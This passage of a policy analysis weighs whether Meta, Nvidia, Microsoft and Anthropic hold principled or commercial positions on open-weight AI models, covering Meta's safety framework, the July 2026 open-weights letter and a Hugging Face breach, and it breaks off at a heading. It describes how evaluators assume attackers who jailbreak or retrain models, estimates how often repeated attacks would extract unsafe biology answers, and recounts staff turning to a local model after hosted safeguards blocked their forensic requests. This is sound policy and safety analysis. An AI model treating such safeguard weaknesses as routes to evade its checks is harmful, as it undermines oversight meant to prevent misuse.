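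The podcast remark is the best evidence in Meta's favour. Zuckerberg made it when openness suited Meta's business, so he had no commercial reason to invent the worry. The memo is weaker evidence because Meta had by then set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, an expensive new laboratory, and would eventually want to earn the money back.

In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported that Zuckerberg was turning Meta towards a model that customers would pay to use. People familiar with the plans said that the company expected to launch a model codenamed Avocado the following spring and might keep it closed so that it could sell access.

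Meta launched Muse Spark, its first closed flagship, on 8 April 2026. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Initially, though, a few outside developers could use Muse Spark through a private API preview. As *Life After Llama* pointed out, this put Meta in a position to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. By 10 July the API was in public preview and Meta had announced no downloadable weights for the model, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*.

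Up to this point, Meta had mostly acted as self-interest would predict. It closed its best model at about the time it began offering access to business customers. There had been some staff changes too, including the departure of Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known defender of open models. But Zuckerberg, who wrote the 2024 essay, was still in charge in 2026, so a change of leadership can't explain the change of policy.

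### A danger and a customer base arrive together

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a different explanation in May and June 2026, saying that safety tests had flagged biological risk and shown that Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing".

This is the case from section 2 in which interest and risk change together, so Meta's move to closed models barely favours either account by itself. In the invented example there, an observer's estimate fell from 50% to 47% after the closing.

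The order of events offers a little evidence about Meta's motives. Four months before Muse Spark appeared, Bloomberg's sources described a plan to sell access to a closed model. If Avocado became Muse Spark, Meta was leaning towards closing it before anyone could have tested the finished model. That suggests the commercial plan would have gone ahead whatever the tests found. But the sources said only that the model might be closed, and developers test unfinished versions during training, so Meta could have seen warning signs by December. It could also have planned to sell the model and then discovered a danger that would have stopped an open release anyway.

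Zuckerberg later offered a third explanation. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026, he wrote that "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", the company would resume releasing some open models. This makes the gap sound like a result of reorganising the laboratory. He did not mention the tests that Wang had cited two months earlier. All three explanations can be true at once. Still, one would expect a company that had held back its flagship over a biological danger to mention it in a long essay with a section on biological danger, if only as good evidence of its restraint.

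### What the April framework required

We can judge Wang's explanation better by looking at the rules it relied on. On the day it launched Muse Spark, Meta announced a stricter version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The rules are in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

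Staff first test a model without its safeguards and rate its risk as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". A high rating means deploying the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, for example by giving a small group with little training the skills for complex biological work. Meta may then deploy the model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. A critical rating applies if even continued development could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if the model would uniquely enable one and no safeguard would be enough.

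Meta's tests depend on how it intends to release the model. For a closed release, testers assume an attacker who can send requests and try to trick the model into answering. For an open release, they also assume an attacker who can retrain the model, so Meta trains it further in the dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. A model can therefore pass the tests for a paid service but fail those for a download. Under these rules, a company can consistently sell access to a model it calls too dangerous to publish, though critics might suspect hypocrisy.

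For biology, the framework gives an illustrative pass mark based on BioTIER, a test of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks. These marks are low for a model that nobody can recall after release. If a model only just passes and each attempt is independent, which is a simplification, someone who asks three times without using attacks has a 49% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. With the attacks, the chance is 94%. Meta could cut that person off from a hosted service, but not from downloaded weights. Meta says it may raise the marks when the form of release increases the risk, but doesn't say by how much.

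The cybersecurity thresholds are more exact. If a model solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and runs harder tests. A single complete break-in to a realistic company network without setting off any alarms, for example, would confirm the high rating.

Meta offers more of the parts of a usable stated condition than most developers do. It has named capabilities, measurements and consequences, and it promises a safety report with each major release. The weakness is in who makes the judgment. Under the April rules, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the rating, and either of them can approve deployment. Wang therefore judged whether Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish while also running Meta's AI, and his success in that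 job depended partly on finding customers for it.

### What changed by October

On 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). That month it also released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. Meta released the Muse Spark 1.2 weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

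Meta published a successor to the model that Wang had judged in May, but never the model itself. We expect the successor to be at least as capable, so if the original was too dangerous to open, something other than capability must have changed.

Meta acknowledged in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that open weights raise concerns of their own. It said it had therefore given the model additional safety post-training, further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, before releasing it. Riley (2026) explains in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that the aim was for the model to remain safe without the protections built into Meta's own services. Meta reported strong safeguards in every category it measured, and said the model met the release thresholds in what it now called the Meta Superintelligence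 Scaling Framework.

This reply is worth taking seriously because Wang had raised a specific problem, and Meta worked on it before publishing anything of similar power. If Meta had made up the danger in May to protect its sales, it would have had no need to solve it by October, except for appearances.

The April rules gave the model two ways to pass, and the reply leaves open which one applied. Meta could have rated the model moderate or lower before adding any safeguards, perhaps because it had removed some dangerous knowledge during training. In that case, the model didn't need the extra post-training to pass. Or Meta could have rated it high and found safeguards strong enough to bring the risk down even against attackers who retrain the model. Other developers of open models would be interested in such safeguards, since researchers have spent years looking for ones that survive fine-tuning,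 and outsiders would want to test them.

A third possibility is that the thresholds changed. The framework had a new name by October, and Meta did not compare the new thresholds with April's in its announcement. Meta could check with two extra tests, scoring the April model against the October thresholds and the October model against the April ones. If the April model passes the October thresholds, the thresholds have become easier. If the October model passes the April thresholds, the model has improved.

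On the day of release, Meta referred readers to a model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available "soon". In its April framework, Meta had promised to update a model's safety report promptly when it opened a closed model. Because Meta published the weights first, outsiders couldn't see the full evidence until it was too late to stop the release.

Meta might also have argued that others had already published models as dangerous as Muse Spark Open. Chinese open models were ahead of it in coding. According to Riley, Kimi K3 scored 85 on a test of work in a computer terminal, while Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, also behind GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. Muse Spark Open came first only on a test of choosing and using software tools, with 89.2. If those scores are a guide to hacking ability, the marginal risk in cybersecurity was probably small, but they don't indicate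 the risk in biology, which was the original worry. Meta had also made this argument harder in April, because its framework measured danger against what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI", and by that standard a rival's open model would not justify publishing another.

### Three licences

Meta has released its open-weight models on very different terms.

| | Llama | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
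|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Nobody | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months |
| Other conditions | Limits on how people may use the model | Keep the licence and copyright notices | Show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label; no military or critical infrastructure use |

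The Open Source Initiative objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted its use, as Entrepreneur noted. The same objection applies to Muse Spark Open, which Meta describes as "open-weight". Only Glimmer has a licence that the Initiative accepts, but a licence alone doesn't make a model open-source AI under the Initiative's definition.

Riley reports that the $20 million limit applies only to companies that sell the model to others as a hosted service. A bank with billions in revenue can still run Muse Spark Open on its own machines, adapt it and build it into its software without paying Meta.

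But the limit covers the part of the market where the release would hurt Meta most. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. Meta showed it running at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a terabyte of memory between them, but most businesses would rather rent a model that size than buy the machines. They can rent it from Meta or from another host, which has to undercut Meta to attract them. Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for $1.25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $4.25 per million of output, according to Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2*. A host that grows beyond $20 million a year needs Meta's agreement, and Meta can ask for a share of the income or refuse. So Meta has given up the customers who run the model themselves or use small hosts, but it keeps some control over the rest.

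The Llama limit affected different companies. Very few businesses have 700 million monthly users, and most of those are Meta's rivals in social media, search and phones. Hosts below that size could sell access to Llama without asking Meta, however much they earned from it. This fits Zuckerberg's 2024 statement, since a company that does not sell access has no need to restrict those that do, but may not want to help a competing platform. When Meta began to sell access, it restricted competing hosts instead of competing platforms.

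Meta gave up any control over who earns money from Glimmer, but it had less to lose, since a model small enough for consumer hardware can't replace a flagship. That makes Glimmer the harmless product described in section 2, which a company that withholds only what is dangerous should be willing to publish. Meta published it with the fewest conditions of the three. This is modest evidence that danger played some part in Meta's other decisions, though a company that simply opens what it can't sell would have done the same.

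### What the October release cost

When Meta promised in August to open Muse Spark 1.2, it had no better model on sale. By the time it did so, it had launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it intends to keep closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) cites Bloomberg for Wang's explanation that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

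Releasing older models openly while keeping the newest one closed is a change from the Llama period, when, as Nolan observed, Meta was more willing than most large technology companies to publish its leading models. A company might do this to please developers while keeping its best customers, who move to the new model as the old one becomes free. Safety concerns would lead to the same pattern, because people understand the newest model's dangers least. The two explanations would predict different decisions about a model that easily passed Meta's safety thresholds but outsold everything else it offered. Meta would release the model if safety were the reason for keeping models closed, and withhold it if the reason were commercial.

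Meta also stood to gain from the release. Fortune described a publicity campaign about competition with China, in which Zuckerberg urged Washington to support American open models. Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to stay centred in the United States, so a company that supplies the leading American model could expect influence and goodwill. One of the companies hosting the model is Nebius, a Dutch company in which Meta has invested heavily, according to Kitson. Meta may therefore benefit if Nebius earns money from the free model.

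Kitson also connects the release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. That seems a weaker motive, because the exemption is for truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk, and Muse Spark Open is very large and has restrictions on commercial, military and infrastructure use. Glimmer would be much more likely to qualify.

Even so, Meta published a model that it was selling at the time, which a company interested only in that model's revenue would not do. In the invented example of section 2, such an act had a likelihood ratio of 4. Here the licence, the newer flagship and the political benefits all made the act less of a sacrifice, so 2 might be fairer, which would take an observer from even odds to 67%. The closing in April is evidence against principled openness. In the same example, closing when outsiders aren't sure the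 danger is real had a ratio of 0.56. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.1, or a probability of 53% that Meta's openness is principled. Other people will choose other numbers, but only fairly extreme ones would lead to a confident verdict in either direction.

### The evidence in the August essay

Zuckerberg's main argument in August was that the safest policy is to distribute superintelligence as widely as possible, because this would keep power balanced. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to repair every system.

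The argument has some force against proposals to leave the most powerful models with a few companies or a government, but it doesn't lead directly to open weights. Meta could give everyone a free personal agent through its own service, and most of the essay is about doing that. Meta would then still hold the weights and could change the agents or switch them off. Someone seriously worried about concentrated power should therefore want the weights published, especially those of the strongest model. Zuckerberg promised "some" open models, and two months later Meta kept its strongest one closed. He could reply that several competing laboratories already provide a balance, which the essay also says would help, but then the case for open weights is weaker than it was in 2024.

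He avoided accusing closed developers in general. He wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be laboratories training powerful models and keeping them "for themselves", even if they cited safety as the reason. This criticism does not directly apply to Muse Wonder, which Meta has launched as a product, but it would apply to any model that Meta used internally and never released.

The essay is less even-handed about evidence. On biology, Zuckerberg wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. This is a reasonable point about motive, but the worry is that AI will let people succeed who could not have before, and a record from before such models existed is weak evidence about that. On the benefits of AI for cybersecurity, he relied on prediction rather than past experience. He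 expected that spreading powerful models would make systems safer over time, and said that this would be certain once superintelligence can verify most of the world's code.

The same standard of evidence has to apply to security and biology, whether it admits forecasts or only the historical record. If forecasts about code that AI will one day verify count, so do forecasts about pathogens that AI might one day help to make, and the two have to be compared on their merits. Zuckerberg called for "additional humility" about biology because there are so few precedents. The same humility would suit his claims about security, since the one recent case he cited, Hugging Face's use of open models after the July break-in, is also very little evidence.

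Zuckerberg was more consistent about foreign models. Meta had a commercial reason to want Chinese open models banned, since several of them beat its own at coding. He still opposed restricting them, a position Meta had in effect already taken by signing the July industry letter. This is some evidence of principle, but his other positions also suited Meta. He wanted fewer restrictions on training data for American developers, and he defended distillation on the ground that people may learn from anything they can observe. Both policies would help a company that is trying to catch up with the leaders. Meta also had a reason of its own to oppose a ban on Chinese models, since a ban might have led officials to regulate American open models next.

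### Conditions, and who applies them

In August Zuckerberg also said of biology that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge, then we should adjust our strategy". With open weights, adjusting after harm appears is too late, because everyone who might repeat the harm already has the model. Meta's framework is much better here because it requires tests before release. If the framework and Zuckerberg's statement ever conflict, people will have to ask which one Meta follows.

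By November, Wang seemed more worried than Zuckerberg. After Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's model Claude had worked out under his guidance, Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps building better AI. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Wang also criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. Zuckerberg had written in August that any laboratory that did not give its AI substantial computing power to improve itself would fall behind, and that Meta and its allies should build enough computing power to do this while using most of it for people's own goals.

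The two positions can be reconciled, since Wang objected to self-improvement without constraints and Zuckerberg proposed a constraint. But the difference matters for future releases. Meta's April framework counted the ability to do a researcher's work autonomously as a warning sign for loss of control. Although Meta can limit how much computing power its own AI spends on such work, it can't control what other people do with weights it has published. If Wang's fear is sincere, it should make Meta slower to release the weights of models that are good at AI research, even when they pose no biological danger.

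Wang would no longer make that decision without a check. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This improves on the April arrangement because the directors don't run the laboratory and their reputations don't depend on its sales. Zuckerberg also stands to lose something if they ever refuse him. But in the same paragraph he called Meta "founder-controlled", and a founder with that much control can replace directors who refuse too often.

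## The July 2026 industry letter in defence of open weights

Meta was one of the 25 companies and organisations that first signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026. A joint letter is harder to test than one company's record, because the signatories have different interests and none of them is accountable for the whole text.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Eight days before the letter, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which could compete with Anthropic's Fable 5 in some coding tests. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave its price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reported that investors sold shares in Nvidia and other chip makers because they feared that cheap,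 efficient models would weaken the case for building so many data centres.

Some officials in Washington had wanted to restrict Chinese models for at least a year. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they had considered putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left, and Kimi K3 revived the plans. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions.

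By the day of the letter, the administration was defending open weights in general while accusing Chinese companies of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The signatories were therefore defending a general policy the government said it already supported. The government had not settled what to do about Chinese models, and the letter doesn't mention China.

The letter's signatories had some reason to worry. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes weeks of debate among senior officials over options that included banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The officials backed off, at least for the time being, after Silicon Valley objected.

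### What the signatories argued

The three-page letter begins with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code now runs most of the internet. The signatories argue that the United States faces a similar choice about AI. They say open weights would let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition at every level from chips to applications, and let customers keep control of their data instead of depending on one provider.

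On safety, the signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but said defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and repair flaws in open models. They also argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern.

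### What the first signatories sell

The table sorts the 25 by their main business. Several would fit in more than one row.

| Main business | First signatories | What they gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | Free models need hardware to run on |
| Cloud and hosting | Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Telnyx | Customers rent machines or services to run the models |
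| Applications and services | Arena, Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow | Cheaper models, and a choice of suppliers |
| Venture capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | The start-ups they fund spend less on models |
| Models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | They may go on publishing weights |
| Non-profit stewardship and advocacy | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Influence, and more open projects to support |

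Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted who was missing and said that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That was wrong about at least two of them. Meta was already offering its closed Muse Spark through a paid API, and Microsoft has for years sold access to OpenAI's closed models through Azure. Mistral is a less clear case because it publishes many of its models but has kept others private, such as Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, and people can reasonably disagree about whether those were at the frontier.

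It would be correct to say, more narrowly, that none of the 25 made most of its money by selling access to a closed model it had developed itself. The first list therefore contained almost nobody who stood to lose much from cheap open models, as one would expect if self-interest decided who signed. But conviction could also explain the list, because a company that believes in openness is unlikely to build its business on closed models.

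### How the list grew, and what a late signature shows

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign on the first day, and press coverage named them as absent. According to the blogger Gupta, the list doubled to 50 within a day and included OpenAI and Google. Amazon was on the list Microsoft had online by 28 July. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and the next day the total on Microsoft's copy of Nvidia's letter was more than 270, including SpaceX. Anthropic, which published its own statement, was the only one of the largest American developers not to sign.

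A signature from a company like OpenAI would have been more informative on the first day, when nobody was yet asking why it had not signed. By the second day, refusing would have brought more bad publicity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed developer would sign on the second day with 95% probability if it believed in open weights, and 85% if it only wanted to avoid criticism. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so an observer who began at even odds should move to 53% that the developer believed in open weights.

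Signing late isn't good evidence of reluctance either. A company's lawyers may need a day to read a text that others wrote, or the company may not have heard about it in time. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reports that Sam Altman said on the first day that he was "glad to see" the support for open weights, and that Elon Musk gave the letter his full backing before SpaceX signed. Google may have been involved from early on. According to The Decoder, executives at Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to protect their market position, and these companies built the case against restrictions. Google also publishes open models regularly, so its signature was consistent with what it was already doing.

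Signing required very little at any stage. No signatory promised to publish a model, pay for one or submit to a test. The beneficiaries had formed something like the consortium that Lerner and Tirole thought open projects need, but the letter did not commit any of them to spend money.

The passage on distillation might have required a larger concession from signatories if it had not also condemned unlawful copying. Willison called it the one surprising note in the letter, since a developer of closed models that defends distillation is defending a way for rivals to copy its work. But the condemnation allowed OpenAI to sign in the same week that it was warning officials about Chinese distillation, and a company that distils other firms' models could also sign without giving up its position.

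### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia had the clearest reason to sign. Its revenue was $96 billion in the quarter that ended two days after the letter, and $89 billion of that came from data centres. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked Jensen Huang whether the rise of open models was good or bad for the company. Huang answered that nearly all open models run on Nvidia's chips and that he was happy as long as models succeeded, whether open or closed.

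But open models particularly benefit Nvidia. The largest cloud companies and OpenAI design some of their own chips, while a hospital or regional cloud company that downloads a model has to buy chips from someone. Nvidia's sales to such customers, along with AI start-ups and national projects, grew by 25% over the previous quarter, almost twice as fast as its sales to the largest cloud companies. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that roughly 70% of venture capital for AI goes on computing. Investors put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, so at that rate start-ups would have spent about $280 billion on computing. Each new company that builds on an open model is a possible customer for chips.

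Nvidia has publicly acknowledged this interest. It first told investors in May 2025 that limits on Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen could hurt its business, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*. Two days before the letter, Axios quoted Huang as saying "Free AI should be great for chips." In an August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia repeated its warning about limits on Chinese models, added Kimi to the examples, and wrote that demand for open models promotes the use of its products worldwide.

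This candour counts against the idea that Nvidia is using its public argument to hide a commercial one. It doesn't help an observer decide whether Nvidia would support open weights without the sales.

Nvidia's own open models are similarly ambiguous. In June it published Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, under a licence maintained by the Linux Foundation. Tom's Hardware reported that it scored 47.7 on a general capability index, while Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. Training a model of Nemotron's size is expensive, so Nvidia has spent money on openness as well as praising it. But Nvidia explained in its annual report that it was releasing Nemotron and its other open models more quickly "in support of market development", which makes the spending closer to an investment than a sacrifice.

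CUDA, the proprietary software that programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's chips, is a better test. Moving that work to another company's chips takes time and money. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund run by students at the University of Iowa, recommended Nvidia's shares partly because this "software lock-in" should support higher profit margins. Yet the letter praises open weights for saving customers from being locked into a single provider, so Nvidia needs to explain why lock-in is acceptable with CUDA if it is bad with OpenAI.

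Nvidia could answer that the safety argument for openness applies more strongly to models than to software for running calculations, such as CUDA, because a model is more likely to behave dangerously in ways that only close study will reveal. It could also point out that customers can run the same open weights on other companies' chips, even if switching is inconvenient. But the arguments about competition and control apply to models and CUDA alike. Nvidia is open where openness increases its sales and closed where it would reduce them, as one would expect from a self-interested company. Opening CUDA fully, so that rivals' chips could run it equally well, would be expensive for Nvidia and therefore good evidence of principle.

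Huang did take some risks. He defended Chinese models while officials were calling them a threat, although Nvidia depends on the same government for export licences. Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which cheap open models could make less valuable. If those investments halved in value, Nvidia would lose about $25 billion, or 28% of one quarter's data-centre revenue, which is a large sum but small next to the business Huang expects open models to bring. He also told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to fear from open models, which would introduce more people to AI and leave many still willing to pay for closed services. If he believed this, he didn't think he was sacrificing anything. Nor would he have seen the fall in Nvidia's share price as a sacrifice if he believed, as he said, that investors had misunderstood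 Kimi K3.

Huang's argument for openness can still be right. He told Axios that companies can run downloaded models in sealed environments, which limits the risk of giving Beijing hidden access, and that a world relying on one model would be more vulnerable to attack. He was less convincing when he called on Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos, its restricted hacking-capable model, to everyone as a service because open models were available anyway. Restricting Mythos is pointless only if open models can do the same damage, and if they can, the case against open weights is stronger than Huang allows.

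### Microsoft's interest

Microsoft guided the letter to publication, according to Willison, and hosts the list of signatories. Its interests are more mixed than Nvidia's. As one of OpenAI's largest investors and a seller of its models, Microsoft would lose from cheaper competition. But it also earns money when customers rent its machines to run open models, and as a maker of office software it can bargain for better prices if OpenAI isn't the only good supplier.

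Microsoft therefore seems to risk a little more than Nvidia by supporting open weights. An observer would need to know how much of Microsoft's cloud income comes from closed models before giving the company much credit for this. The Decoder describes a fear that OpenAI and Anthropic might use the government to secure their position. That fear also gives Microsoft a commercial reason to object, even though it profits when OpenAI does well.

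### Two standards of proof

The signatories deserve credit for admitting the main objection to their position, which many advocates leave out. They wrote that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

They did not examine the admission in much depth. Their evidence that openness makes AI safer is mostly the comparison with open-source software, where many people can read the code to find flaws and everyone can install the fix. Weights differ in both respects. Researchers can test a published model, but they can't read its billions of numbers the way they read code. If they find that the model helps people make weapons, the developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants the dangerous one will keep it.

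The signatories also held their opponents to a higher standard of evidence than themselves. They favoured protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and objected to the assumption that closed models are safer by default, which is fair because that assumption is untested. But they offered no measurement to support their own claim that openness improves safety, saying only that it "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

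"Premature" has a similar problem. A restriction can be premature only if it would be timely at some later point, and the letter names no capability, test or date that would mark that point. OpenAI could read the word as allowing a ban on a model that failed a government evaluation, while another signatory could read it as ruling out every ban until after a disaster. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) called the letter vague enough to support various readings. That vagueness probably helped it attract more signatories.

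Others were more specific at the time. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed testing every model, open or closed, for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. The proposal still needs pass marks and someone to judge the results, but it specifies what kind of finding would justify a restriction, and it treats American and Chinese models alike.

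The best defence of the signatories is that thresholds do not belong in a three-page letter. They were objecting to broad measures that officials might have adopted within weeks, which did not require them to design a better ban. Getting 25 organisations to agree on a test for biological risk could have taken months. Some signatories also have their own conditions. Meta and OpenAI have both published frameworks that specify capabilities and consequences, and an observer should judge the two companies by those frameworks.

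This defence explains the omission in July well enough, but it works less well for what came later, since the coalition kept growing and had time to write a longer document. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops open security tools. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia conceded that people can misuse open models, and opposed "blanket restrictions" while supporting rigorous evaluation and clear rules against misuse. Nvidia was clearer there about what it opposes, but still didn't specify a result that would lead it to accept a limit on a particular model.

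### The Hugging Face incident

Nvidia's main evidence for the alliance was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nvidia wrote that closed AI tools had blocked essential forensic work, so Hugging Face used an open model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. Nvidia concluded that defenders need "open, frontier agentic systems".

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the first-hand account. It was published on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face's staff first sent the attacker's commands to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline and identify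 which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, in hours instead of days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

So the central fact in Nvidia's version is accurate. But Hugging Face described GLM-5.2's part as analysis, and separately listed the steps that contained the attack, such as closing the original hole, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. It also drew a more limited lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", a sentence Nvidia left out. Hugging Face earns its money from open models and could have claimed more, which makes its account more believable.

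Companies might also avoid having requests blocked in an emergency by getting approved in advance. OpenAI (2026) has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' security capabilities. Open weights keep some advantage, because an approved company would still have to send its attacker's data to an outside provider, and small organisations may never apply.

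How strongly the incident supports the letter depends on the restriction. It is good evidence against a ban on Chinese models, because a ban could have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used, GLM-5.2. It is weaker evidence against limits on much more capable open models, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job.

### The non-profit signatories

Anyone who attributes the whole letter to money has to explain why the Linux Foundation and Mozilla supported it, since neither sells chips or rents out data centres. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argued that much of an AI agent's safety depends on the software around the model, which outsiders can test and audit if it is open. The foundation has made similar arguments about other software for many years, so it would be odd if it had taken a different position on AI.

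The non-profit signatories also have an interest in openness. The Linux Foundation depends heavily on corporate members and manages the licence that Nvidia chose for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it gains work and influence as open models spread. Mozilla has built much of its public identity on openness. Both gain much less than Nvidia does, and both supported open software long before there was an AI market to profit from. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that signed later, is a stronger example of principled openness because it has published not only weights but also training data, which most of the commercial signatories withhold.

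In Yandle's terms, these groups are the Baptists of the coalition and the chip and cloud companies are its bootleggers. Advocates of restriction are also a mix of the two. The non-profits' support suggests that people can reach the letter's conclusion without a large financial motive, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia would have reached it if open models reduced its sales.

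## Anthropic, a closed developer that asks for testing of open models

So far we have mostly questioned the motives of companies that praise open weights. If the four tests only ever counted against those companies, we would have to doubt the tests. Anthropic is the obvious advocate of restriction to apply them to. It sells access to closed models, so it could profit from rules that held back open rivals, and it was the only one of the largest American developers that declined to sign the July letter.

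### Three measures instead of a ban

Amodei set out Anthropic's position in a statement on 27 July 2026, describing two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government builds stronger models than the United States has and uses them for conquest or repression. Open weights are irrelevant to this fear, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. The lesser fear is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Amodei thinks open weights may carry more risk here, because developers can't easily guard, monitor or withdraw them. But stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

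He asked for three other measures, which would cost different people money.

| Measure | Cost to Anthropic | Who else would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China | Small, since it doesn't sell chips | Chip makers such as Nvidia, and Chinese laboratories |
| Act against industrial-scale distillation | Small, and it would protect Claude from copying | Developers that train on closed models' outputs, many of which publish weights |
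| Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Possible delays to its most valuable products | Every developer near the frontier, especially those that publish weights |

So two of the three would mainly burden other companies, but they may still be good policy. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones, and a critic has to answer that argument no matter who benefits.

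The measure against distillation raises a question of consistency. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found the complaint hard to understand from an industry that has itself faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion, according to Axios. A possible answer in Amodei's statement is that his main objection is to an authoritarian state catching up. If so, Anthropic should worry much less about an American start-up that distils Claude on the same scale. We could judge from its reaction to such a case whether it is defending national security or its product.

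Mandatory testing is the only one of the three that would clearly bind Anthropic, but it would burden developers of open models more. A closed model can pass with the help of safeguards that run on its developer's servers, while testers of an open model have to assume that an attacker will remove its safeguards. This difference in risk justifies treating open models more strictly, but Anthropic would still benefit from it.

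### A claim of consistency and a growing business

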